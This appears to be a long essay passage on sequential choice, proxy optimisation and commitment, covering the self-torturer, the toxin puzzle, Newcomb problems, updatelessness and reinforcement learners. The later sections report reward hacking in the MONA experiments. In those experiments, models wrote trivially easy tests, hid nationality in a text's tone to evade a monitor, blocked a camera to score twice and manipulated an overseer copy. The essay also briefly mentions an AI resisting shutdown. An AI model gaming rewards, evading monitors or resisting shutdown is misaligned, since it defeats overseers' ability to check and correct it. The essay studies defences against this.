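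Giving each state a score prevents such gains, because the differences between scores add up to zero around any loop. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used this fact to find a safe way to reward progress. In the simplest version, the agent's bonus for a move is the score of the new state minus the score of the old one. The cyclist would lose as much riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it. An agent that stayed in the intermediate state would get no bonus and would still lose 1 per step.

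Scores don't help Mona, though. The differences in her bank balance already add up to zero around any loop, and she still goes to 1,000. Neth makes the more general point that people who satisfy the axioms of decision theory, including transitivity, are sure to maximise some utility function, but that function could be very far from what they care about.

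## Choosing a whole policy in advance

The self-torturer reaches setting 1,000 by comparing each setting only with the next. If he compared whole courses of action, he could ask whether the extra money was worth the extra pain between any two settings, however far apart. Between 0 and 1,000 the answer is clearly no, though it seems to be yes for every pair of neighbouring settings. White argues that the wider comparison should guide him.

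The main reason to choose a policy in advance is that comparing complete results gives full weight to harms that are negligible one at a time. But if the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 300, he will still prefer 301 when he gets there, and he will still be able to turn the dial. He needs a way to stick to the plan. He can have something outside himself enforce it, treat it as settled unless something goes wrong with it, or conclude that reason requires him to carry out a good plan even when another act now looks better.

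### Binding oneself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens but fears that their singing will lure him into danger. He has his companions tie him to the mast and tells them to resist his attempts to get free, so he can't choose to follow the singing and doesn't need a strong will to resist it.

A milder method is to make the tempting option less attractive. The woman who keeps spending her retirement contributions might join a scheme at work that starts in a month and then pays part of her wages into a fund. In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she pays a significant penalty if she withdraws money and must give a month's notice to leave the scheme. The notice period helps because she has to decide about each payment while it is still a month away, when she prefers to save. If she hates breaking promises, promising a friend that she will save may be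 enough.

A penalty could also help the person who wanted 100 on day 13 but took 50 on day 10. On day 10, the 100 is worth only 25 to them, so a fine of more than 25 for taking the 50 would keep them waiting. On day 0 they should be glad to agree to the fine, because they expect never to pay it. But they have to foresee the temptation, since a naive person would see no need for a fine.

Binding oneself raises no puzzle about rationality, since the person still takes the best option open at each moment. The difficulties are practical. The arrangements can take a lot of time, energy and money to make, and they may hold when they shouldn't, as the ropes tying Odysseus to the mast would have if his ship had started to sink.

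### Plans that resist revision

People also keep plans that nobody enforces. Michael Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) points out that people often settle on partial plans, fill them in later, and rely on them to organise their own activities and coordinate with others. They would lose most of these benefits if they reopened every plan whenever another option looked slightly better. Bratman therefore thinks there is rational pressure to keep a plan unless there is a problem with it.

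That would be enough to help Abraham. At the mountain, his preferences allow him either to go on or to turn back, so if his plan determines which he does, he will not make the journey for nothing. For this, Bratman has to reject John Broome's view that deciding to do something creates no reason to do it.

The self-torturer actually prefers to turn the dial again, so Bratman adds a no-regret condition for such cases. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare divide it into two parts: if you kept to the plan, you would be glad at its end, and if you abandoned it, you would regret doing so. A self-torturer who stops at 300 will be glad, while one who keeps revising his plan will end up in agony and regret it.

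Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine someone who revises her plan only once. She plans to stop at setting 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has $10,000 more, feels no different and has nothing to regret. Bratman's answer, as White reports it, is that the self-torturer should see his original plan as his best chance of staying off the slippery slope. This is a good answer for most people, since whatever persuaded them to continue at 25 will probably persuade them again at 26, but not for someone who reliably stops one setting late.

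In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Edward Hinchman offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and argues that commitment depends on a kind of trust in oneself. Bratman's position has also shifted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his recent work suggests that a person who should keep to a plan may be under rational pressure to change their present preferences rather than act against them.

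### The toxin puzzle

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen go further than Bratman by defending resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan one did well to adopt, even when another act now looks better. Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) is the standard test of how far this should go.

A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. Once you have the money, you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

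| What you do | Money | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink, then drink | $1 million | One day |
| Intend to drink, then don't | $1 million | None |
| Never intend to drink | None | None |

The second row is the best, but you cannot plan for it, because someone who plans to change their mind does not intend to drink. You could bind yourself by promising to give all your money to your least favourite political party, or by hiring a hitman to kill you, if you don't drink. But the contract forbids such arrangements and the use of hypnotists.

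Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they want to, just as they cannot believe whatever they want to. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it.

Gauthier and McClennen disagree about the last part. Their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, goes roughly like this:

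1. A rational person follows the way of deliberating that best serves their concerns.
2. Someone who always picks the act that best serves their concerns will not drink the toxin. They can foresee this, so they cannot form the intention, and they get nothing.
3. Someone who carries out the plans they did well to adopt can form the intention. They get $1 million for a day of illness, a price they are glad to pay.
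4. The second way of deliberating is therefore better, and it requires them to drink.

The obvious objection is that by the afternoon the money is already in the bank, and drinking only makes you ill. The argument shows that you benefit from being someone who would drink, but this does not make drinking rational. In an example from Derek Parfit, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

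A defender of resolute choice could reply that Moe has stopped deliberating, while the person with the toxin is deliberating in the way that benefits them most. But this reply assumes the first premise, which is the one in dispute. The MIT notes raise a related worry about a strong form of resolution, in which a person always follows the ranking they had when they made the plan. The worry is that this leaves them too little to decide when the time comes and makes them more like a machine.

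Bratman's condition does not support drinking the toxin, because you will have nothing to regret if you keep the money and don't drink. This fits common opinion. Most philosophers agree that the self-torturer should resist temptation, but there is no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. By stopping at 300, the self-torturer prevents a result he would hate, whereas the toxin drinker gets all the benefit from the intention and none from the drink. So it is reasonable to favour resolve only in the first case, although anyone who does so, and knows it, cannot collect the million.

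### Acting as if one had planned

White thinks that accounts based on when to revise an intention leave part of the self-torturer's mistake unexplained. Suppose he never makes a plan and just assumes that he will stop before the pain gets too bad, but he ends up at setting 1,000. He has not broken any rule about revising intentions, because he never formed an intention, yet he has surely made a mistake.

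Failing to plan is not the main error of the self-torturer who reaches 1,000. Another self-torturer might also make no plan but happen to stop in good time. He would be equally at fault for not planning, yet he would have avoided the main error.

White proposes that the self-torturer should choose as if he had planned all along. He may turn the dial only if that turn could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start, whether or not he made one. To decide which plans are reasonable, White tentatively adopts Erik Carlson's rule that the self-torturer should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one.

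This works well for Sam, who ignored differences in pain of less than 6 units and went to 1,000. He prefers 202 to every lower setting. Settings below 198 have a lower true value than 202, and when he compares 202 with settings from 198 up, he ignores the extra pain and prefers the extra money. But he prefers 197 to 204, because the difference in pain is about 7 units, which is too large for him to ignore. No setting above 202 passes the test, so he should stop there. He loses almost nothing compared with Vera, who stopped at 200, and he doesn't have to change any of his preferences.

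If the self-torturer cannot compare some settings, Carlson suggests that he consider only, say, every fiftieth one and look for the highest of these that he prefers to all the earlier ones. The gaps should be just large enough for him to find a point where going further is definitely worse.

White's rule also lets Barry accept his single injection. Planning to take setting 800 is reasonable if the only alternative is 799, but not if 300 is also available.

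The rule tells people to consider options they can no longer take, which looks like the sunk-cost mistake that Gustafsson found in a similar rule. White answers with an example about a promise to buy milk on the way home. If the nearest shop closes unexpectedly early, that excuses coming home without milk. But someone who goes for a beer until the shop closes should walk to a shop farther away. There was nothing wrong with having the beer, but planning to have it and skip the milk would have meant planning to break the promise. White concludes that people can be responsible for a whole course of action, such as turning the dial from 0 to 400, as well as for its latest step.

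The rule applies only if the person could have planned for the present situation and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly. This excludes most ordinary decisions. For example, White could not have planned a week ahead exactly how long to spend on email today.

White's rule is less helpful to someone who has already gone too far. At setting 998, it is unclear whether a plan to stop there would have been more or less unreasonable than a plan to go on to 999, and White accepts that the original plans may then no longer matter. The toxin puzzle raises another difficulty. A plan not to drink would have cost you $1 million, so it seems unreasonable, and White's rule then seems to require you to drink. White could avoid this by judging plans only by the results of carrying them out, not by the benefits of having them.

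### Policies that someone can predict

The billionaire pays for an intention, whether or not it is carried out. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A powerful predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

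Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in them and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the one alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because people who take one can expect to find the million. A person choosing a policy in advance would also choose to take one box. Even if the predictor is right only 75% of the time, always taking one box brings $750,000 on average, compared with $251,000 for always taking both.

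The best policy can therefore require an act that looks worse when the time comes. How far in advance you choose the policy also matters. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that if the prediction came from your DNA at birth, causal decision theory would recommend taking both boxes even if you chose your policy years ahead, at any time after you were born.

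Counterfactual mugging is a harder case. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses you $100. Someone who pays anyway is called updateless, because they follow the policy that looked best before they learned how the coin landed.

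Refusing to pay need not be inconsistent. In a comment on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a reader points out that a sophisticated chooser expects to refuse and never plans to pay. Another replies that, before the toss, such a person would still turn themselves into someone who pays if they could. It is debatable whether that is a defect, since someone can want to be different without choosing badly.

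### Demski's two-stage method

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) describes how a computer program can choose its policy early and still learn later. The program uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The program first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning later, better beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for longer and applies the rule.

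Suppose such a program faces Newcomb's problem and can compute far more than the predictor, so it can work out what is in the opaque box before choosing. If it then takes the better option given the contents, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves the opaque box empty. With Demski's method, the program chooses its policy before it can work out the contents. The predictor can simulate this short early stage, so the program gets more money with a policy of taking only the opaque box.

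Choosing a policy in advance does not always mean following evidential decision theory. In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends you a letter asking for money if either a disaster is coming or you would pay, but not both. Suppose the probability of disaster is 1%. If your policy is to pay, you get the letter whenever there is no disaster, so you pay 99% of the time. If your policy is to refuse, you get the letter only when there is a disaster. Paying is therefore good evidence that no disaster is coming, but it doesn't prevent one. Demski's method leads the program to refuse.

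Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick" and describes a problem that it probably does not solve. A program gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but a troll blows up the bridge, leaving the program with 0, whenever it crosses only as a random experiment. A program that starts out believing that crossing is bad will cross only in experiments, and each will confirm its belief. Demski sketches a proof that even a program with better initial beliefs would eventually stop crossing. In a comment, Paul Christiano doubted the proof.

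### Reaching the policy one act at a time

Someone who judges only the present act might still reach the best policy if they are unsure where they are. Perhaps the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating you, and you might be the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real opaque box. If you are not, it costs you $1,000. With equal chances of each, taking one box is better by

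0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

even under causal decision theory.

Cooper and colleagues extend this idea to problems where parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, respond to the chooser's policy. They prove that if the response changes smoothly with the policy, there are beliefs about one's location under which causal decision theory permits every policy that is best in advance. This generalises Piccione and Rubinstein's result that the absent-minded driver's best policy passes a similar test.

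But causal decision theory may also permit bad policies. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are suspects who can each cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora has to choose twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates.

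Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

If Theodora simulated Dorothea three times before each choice and followed the majority with probability 5/6, there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Dorothea would therefore give herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. With that belief, causal decision theory permits three policies.

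| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these policies is the best available, and the second is the worst. Dorothea therefore has to compare whole policies to find the right one, like the forgetful driver, who could not improve on "always B" by changing one turn.

The proof also depends on the predictor responding smoothly. Some predictors respond with a jump, for instance by filling the box only if the chance of taking one box is at least 95%. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about one's location make the best policy permissible. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense, roughly, if the person takes seriously the chance of being any exact copy of themselves that may exist and gives no weight to situations that cannot arise.

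It is also unclear why people should hold these beliefs if the predictor does not simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps a person should identify with anything that behaves exactly as they do. Without an argument like this, the beliefs look as if someone chose them to get the right answer.

### What a learner settles on

A program that learns by trial and error may have no beliefs about simulations. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate the reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others.

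In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to p, the learner's chance of taking one box. The other box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore brings 10p on average and taking both brings 10p + 5, so a learner with policy p gets

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

A learner that always takes one box gets 10, while one that always takes both gets only 5. Yet whatever the learner's policy, taking both boxes gets it 5 more than taking one. As long as it keeps trying both actions, it will estimate that taking both is better, so it cannot settle on always taking one box, which would get it twice as much.

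Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every action taken is the best one given that the learner follows that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, but a learner that stops experimenting may keep doing it because it no longer finds out that taking both would bring more.

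The same thing could happen on the road. Suppose a self-driving car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The results may favour careful driving. But if its makers then sell many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut in front of them, and the benefits will shrink. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because it tested individual careful acts rather than a policy that other drivers could learn to exploit.

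Sometimes a learner can't settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict your policy and goes to the city where you are more likely to be. The best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it keeps switching between them.

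Bellman's equation also fails in Newcomb's problem, because the reward for an action depends on the learner's whole policy as well as its situation. Learners that estimate the value of whole policies don't have this difficulty. Bell and colleagues report that earlier studies usually found that such learners settled on the best policy they considered.

### When two people commit early

Updateless choosers can reach bad outcomes when they deal with each other. Suppose two negotiators can each press hard or give way. If both give way, each gets 3. If only one presses, the one who presses gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both press, the talks collapse and both get 0.

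A negotiator who waits to see what the other does will give way if the other presses, since giving way then yields 1 and pressing yields 0. The other can exploit this by committing to press. So each has a reason to commit first, before learning anything about the other. If a negotiator thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will give way, pressing has an expected payoff of 3.2 and giving way only 2.6. If both think this and commit to pressing, both get 0.

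Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that such races to commit could be a serious problem even for extremely intelligent agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in a comment that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted.

Soto agreed, but replied that an updateless agent must still decide in advance which acts will depend on what it learns. If its acts depend on more of what it learns, it can respond better to some situations, but other agents may be able to exploit it. Soto thinks no rule can settle this choice independently of the agent's initial beliefs, so agents with different initial beliefs may choose policies that clash.

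Another commenter proposed updating on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations, so that nobody would have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubted that the line between the two was sharp or that everyone would respect it. The proposal would remove one reason to commit hastily, but each negotiator would also need to know that the other had adopted it.

### What a policy can cost

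The first difficulty is finding a good policy. A chooser who may face 30 different situations, with two options in each, has more than a billion policies to compare. Bellman's method often makes this manageable, but it works only if the chooser remembers what matters and the rewards do not depend on the policy itself. For a forgetful chooser, even one with a single fixed goal, the problem is NP-hard. People get by with partial plans, as Bratman describes, so they still have to make many choices one at a time.

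Choosing a policy early can also commit the chooser to decisions based on poor information. Demski's program has to choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it learns whatever it would do better to ignore. Demski offers no principled way to find that moment, and adds that the program cannot replace its policy after thinking for longer. The policy may make good use of new information, but the program chose it using its early beliefs. Bratman and White leave people freer to change their plans. Bratman's pressure to keep a plan applies only while there is no problem with the plan, and White's rule lapses if circumstances change in a way the person could not reasonably have foreseen.

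Finally, planning ahead may lead a person who optimises a proxy to pursue the wrong goal more thoroughly. Mona judged the dial only by her bank balance. A costly turn would have stopped her at 150, but because she planned the whole course, she went past it to 1,000.

Resolve can make this worse. Suppose that at setting 300, where the true value is 73, Mona begins to wonder whether the pain matters. If she keeps to her plan, she will lose another 1,575 units. Under Bratman's condition, she would be free to abandon the plan if she expected to regret the pain once she reached 1,000. But if she will still be judging by her bank balance then, she will be glad she kept going, and by that condition she should keep turning the dial.

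## Checking choices one at a time

Mona would have lost less if someone had stopped her at setting 300 than if she had kept to her plan. A person can also choose step by step and add a local check, a test that can block a single step without anyone planning the whole course.

### Permission to pass up the better act

Suppose you are writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon you would rather read one more newspaper article than go back to work, and one article will not stop you from finishing the book. But if you follow that preference every time, you will never finish it. Tenenbaum and Raffman call writing the book a vague project because it doesn't require any exact amount of work.

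They contrast writing a book with buying milk on the way home when seven shops along the route sell it. Someone who has passed six of the shops has to stop at the seventh to get milk. A writer has no such last chance, because no single extra minute of work makes the difference between a book and no book.

Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that a vague project, such as writing a book, brings one requirement and many permissions. The requirement is to do enough over the whole period to produce an acceptable book. Each permission lets you work on the book at a particular moment, even if reading would be better considering that moment alone. Without such permissions, nobody could meet the requirement by choosing rationally. The permissions have limits, since you may not keep typing while someone you love is in a burning building.

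On this view, a person can be irrational over a year without being irrational at any moment in it. The philosopher Paul Weirich disagrees. He holds that a rational person swims the English Channel only if starting, continuing and finishing are each the best thing to do at the time.

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits him to stop at any setting, but the second rules out stopping straight away, so he should stop somewhere in between. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he needs no plan for this, just as people who take a break to surf the web usually stop in time without having picked the exact moment in advance.

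The permissions also explain why the self-torturer with amnesia seemed rational when he accepted every offer. A person has such a permission only if they know that their choices form a series. The amnesiac thinks each offer is the only one, so he has no reason to refuse it. Barry, who will get a single injection, is in the same position, though he could refuse if researchers were running similar experiments all over his university. So this remedy needs only enough memory for the self-torturer to know that he is in a series and roughly how far he has gone.

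It also achieves only a little. Suppose any setting from 100 to 350 on the dial with invented numbers gives an acceptable mix of money and comfort. Someone who stops at 350 has met the requirement, but the true value there is only 43.75, compared with 100 at the best setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that their account does not identify a best stopping point. If a person's projects conflict, as they would for someone who wants as much money as possible and no pain at all, instrumental reasoning requires only that the person revise at least one.

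A more serious problem is that being permitted to stop does not make anyone stop. The self-torturer is permitted to stop at every setting, but he is usually also permitted to go on. If he never stops, he reaches setting 1,000 without having taken a step that was wrong by itself.

### Marking some outcomes as unacceptable

Chrisoula Andreou instead bases the limit on how good the outcomes are. A person whose preferences form a loop can still sort outcomes into categories such as excellent, fair and terrible. Andreou calls these judgements appraisals, and they differ from preferences because they concern how good an outcome is, not whether it is better than another. On Andreou's view, someone with cyclic preferences goes wrong if they end up with an outcome in a lower category than one they could have had.

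The self-torturer prefers setting 1,000 to setting 999, but he would call both terrible and setting 100 good. To use this check, he only has to judge his current setting and know that better categories were available to him. He does not have to remember his earlier choices.

The boundaries between the categories are vague, however, and no single turn clearly takes him from good to fair. If he waits for a turn that does, he may wait too long. He can avoid this by stopping while the setting is still clearly good, though he gives up some money.

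Appraisals also miss small losses. Alex, who paid three dollars to get back to his original computer, would put having that computer and $97 in the same category as having it and $100. A check based on categories alone would let every trade through, at least until Alex had lost enough money to change the category.

### Never choosing worse than a refused option

A stricter check compares each option with those the person has already turned down. In the simplest version, a person never takes an option they like less than one they refused earlier. Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended rules of this kind for choosers with incomplete preferences.

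The rule also helps some people whose preferences form a loop. It lets Alex trade computer C and a dollar for B, because he prefers B. But he must stop there, because trading B and another dollar for A would leave him with A and $98, and he prefers C with $100, which he has already refused.

It works well for Sam too, who ignores differences in pain below 6 units. Leaving a setting counts as refusing it. He may go up to 203, because he doesn't prefer any lower setting, but not to 204, because he prefers 198. How well he does depends on how many refused settings he can remember when he considers the next one.

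| Refused settings Sam remembers | Where he stops | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | −1,500 |
| The last one | 600 | −300 |
| The last two | 401 | −1 |
| The last five | 203 | 99.98 |
| All of them | 203 | 99.98 |

The dial only goes up, so Sam can read the refused settings off it. Someone working through job offers or house viewings would have to keep a record of the ones they refused.

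Apart from Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs, the rule can leave a person with no option it allows, a problem that does not show up in the dial example. If a landslide blocked the path up the mountain after Abraham had set out, he could only go home, and the rule would forbid that. To be usable, the rule needs an exception for such cases, or the person following it needs enough foresight to avoid them.

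### Stopping before the proxy does harm

None of these checks would help Mona. She prefers each setting to all the earlier ones, and setting 1,000 is excellent if judged by her bank balance. Someone who optimises a proxy needs a check that uses some information about the true goal.

Karwowski and colleagues show that a limit on the proxy's error can be enough. Think again of the person in a walled field who walks north-east because the true goal lies in roughly that direction. Suppose they know that the proxy is wrong by an angle of at most θ. In the open field, each metre they walk takes them one metre further north-east. Along a wall, it takes them less far. They should stop when

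gain in the proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ.

If θ is 45 degrees, the limit is about 0.71. A wall that runs east-north-east gives a gain of 0.92 per metre, so the walker can follow it. A wall that runs east-south-east gives only 0.38, so they should stop there. If the true goal is to get north, stopping keeps them from walking away from it.

But the true goal could equally be to get east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, and then following the second wall would have brought the walker closer to it. The walker cannot tell which goal is the true one, so they stop as soon as going further would set back any goal within the limit. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the proxy rises more slowly on each stretch than on the one before, this stopping point has the best worst case of any on the path.

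They tested the rule in the same artificial environments in which optimising a proxy had often made the true reward fall. The true reward never fell with the rule, but the agents lost an average of between 10% and 44% of it by stopping early, depending on the environment. Half of the agents lost almost nothing in environments with random connections between states, while half lost more than about 42% in a grid with a cliff along one edge.

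The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real error exceeds the limit, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest designers could estimate the error from the amount of training data, or by asking experts to judge the true reward. They recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential.

Neth discusses a simpler version, "chill optimization", that needs no angle. The chooser builds the best proxy they can, pursues it until things start to get worse, then stops and looks for a better one. They only have to notice whether the true goal is rising or falling, without measuring it. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, someone who starts with 3 of each would stop when the spare resources ran out, with true utility very close to its maximum.

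Neth finds this plausible for public policy but raises several objections. True utility may fall from the first step, leaving the chooser slightly worse off than at the start. People may not notice the fall if true utility depends on things nobody can measure. A natural disaster or an opponent may have caused the fall, and the proxy may still be doing good. Even when people know that a proxy is failing, laws or institutions may keep them using it. An AI system might also resist being switched off, although Neth thinks that problem is probably easier to solve than finding an ideal proxy for every situation.

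He adds that the effects of pursuing a proxy may come late. Suppose the pain from each turn of the dial arrived 100 turns later. Life would seem to improve until setting 300. Someone who stopped there would end up with a true value of 75 once all the pain had arrived, whereas stopping at 200 would have left them with 100.

The angle rule avoids some of these difficulties because it uses only the proxy and the distance moved. But someone still has to set the limit on the error, and if they do so by judging the true reward, they need some of the knowledge that Neth doubts people have.

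### Changing what the proxy includes

A chooser who has stopped can replace the proxy and continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a way to do this that leads to the best possible state. It uses each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility changes per unit of resources spent on that feature. At any time, the proxy should include the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, while the others stay constant. The optimiser then moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

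In their example, a company recommends content, and the squares of its four features cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose it has 7 units each of revenue and engagement but only 1 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 16. The sensitivity of a feature is 1 divided by twice its amount, so a small part of the 100 adds seven times as much utility when used for diversity or well-being as when used for revenue or engagement.

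| Proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Revenue + diversity | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 18 |
| Engagement + well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two proxies, each of which leaves out half of what matters, take the company to the best result.

Neth objects that the method requires the company to measure well-being, which it left out of the proxy because it was extremely hard to measure. To calculate sensitivities, the company also has to know how true utility responds to every feature. While it pursues one pair of features, it must hold the others constant, although it may be unable to observe them. The proof also relies on Compactness, which excludes any true utility that has a lower limit.

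He still accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. Pursuing several proxies at once can help too, but all of them may leave out the same thing. Karwowski and colleagues describe a less demanding procedure in which the chooser stops at the limit, gets a more accurate estimate of the true reward, and continues. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the estimates eventually become exact. Getting information about the true reward takes a lot of resources, but the chooser does so only when the present estimate is no longer good enough to continue safely.

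### Approval from someone who looks ahead

A reinforcement learning agent may find a harmful plan that nobody would recognise from its individual steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone.

Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Bellman's method judges an action by r(s,a) + V(s′), its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. MONA uses

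r(s,a) + A(s,a)

instead, where A(s,a) is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent gets no credit at one step for rewards that it collects at another. It therefore has no reason to set up a trick for later unless the overseer approves of the step that does so.

If the overseer's approval equalled V(s′), MONA would choose as well as Bellman's method. If it equalled the value of continuing as a particular expert would, the agent would do at least as well as that expert. An agent under MONA can therefore take the future into account, but its foresight has to come from the overseer.

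Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests and for passing them, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. It scored well in training but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but better on the separate tests, although the rewards for each step were the same.

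In the second, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text instead. It described an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, and doubtfully for an otherwise identical English one. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without using it.

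The third setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the game. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures from the original team's published data for agents that used neural networks.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
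|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

This overseer was ideal, because its approval came from a policy that already behaved well. Even when Farquhar and colleagues added large errors to the approval, they could find an agent that did the task without cheating, but that agent had to look more than one step ahead.

### What approval costs

An agent trained with MONA will miss good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In January 2025 they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most bad behaviour. They saw it as preparation for systems whose plans people could no longer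 follow.

Approval has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance. The more an overseer uses the results of a step to improve their judgement, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training. In the loan test, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The agent soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of the text, and nationality affected the decisions again.

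Real overseers also have to learn what to approve. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera test with models that estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. With the best of these, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so longer training might raise that figure. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails to get one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to get two in, as cheating requires.

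### When every step passes

MONA removes an agent's reason to plan a trick over several steps. But the self-torturer reaches 1,000 without planning anything. Each step does him a little harm, and an overseer who judges single steps may overlook it as easily as he does. MONA therefore helps with the dial only if the overseer can already see the harm that the self-torturer misses. As overseer, Sam would approve all 1,000 turns. Vera, who judges each setting by its true value, would refuse the turn from 200 to 201.

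Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA guarantees nothing about a whole series of steps. An agent may take the first step of a harmful plan because that step is worthwhile on its own, then find the second step attractive once it gets there. Letting the agent look a little further ahead does not always help. In their example, an agent that considers one step gets 91 in total, while one that considers two gets −91.

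They advise designers to keep each step small enough that it can't do unacceptable harm and the overseer can judge it accurately. This is sensible protection against large harms, but it can make matters worse when harms add up, because smaller steps are easier to dismiss. The overseer also needs to compare situations that are several steps apart.

### How far apart to put the checks

Suppose Mona uses her bank balance to decide whether to turn the dial, and Vera checks on her every 100 settings. Vera can stop her but cannot turn the dial back.

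| Setting | True value | Change since the last check | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | +75 | +75 |
| 200 | 100 | +25 | +100 |
| 300 | 75 | −25 | +75 |
| 400 | 0 | −75 | 0 |
| 500 | −125 | −125 | −125 |

If Vera compares each setting with the one at the last check, she stops Mona at 300, with a true value of 75. If she compares it only with the start, she lets Mona pass 400, where the true value is the same as at 0, and stops her at 500, with a true value of −125. Comparing only with the start detects just the strong form of the failure, a result worse than the starting point. Even if Vera checked after every turn, she would not stop Mona until 401, after all the gains were lost.

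Both checks come after the harm. If Vera could predict the pain, she could ask at setting 200 whether the next 100 settings were worth having, and stop Mona there with the full 100 units.

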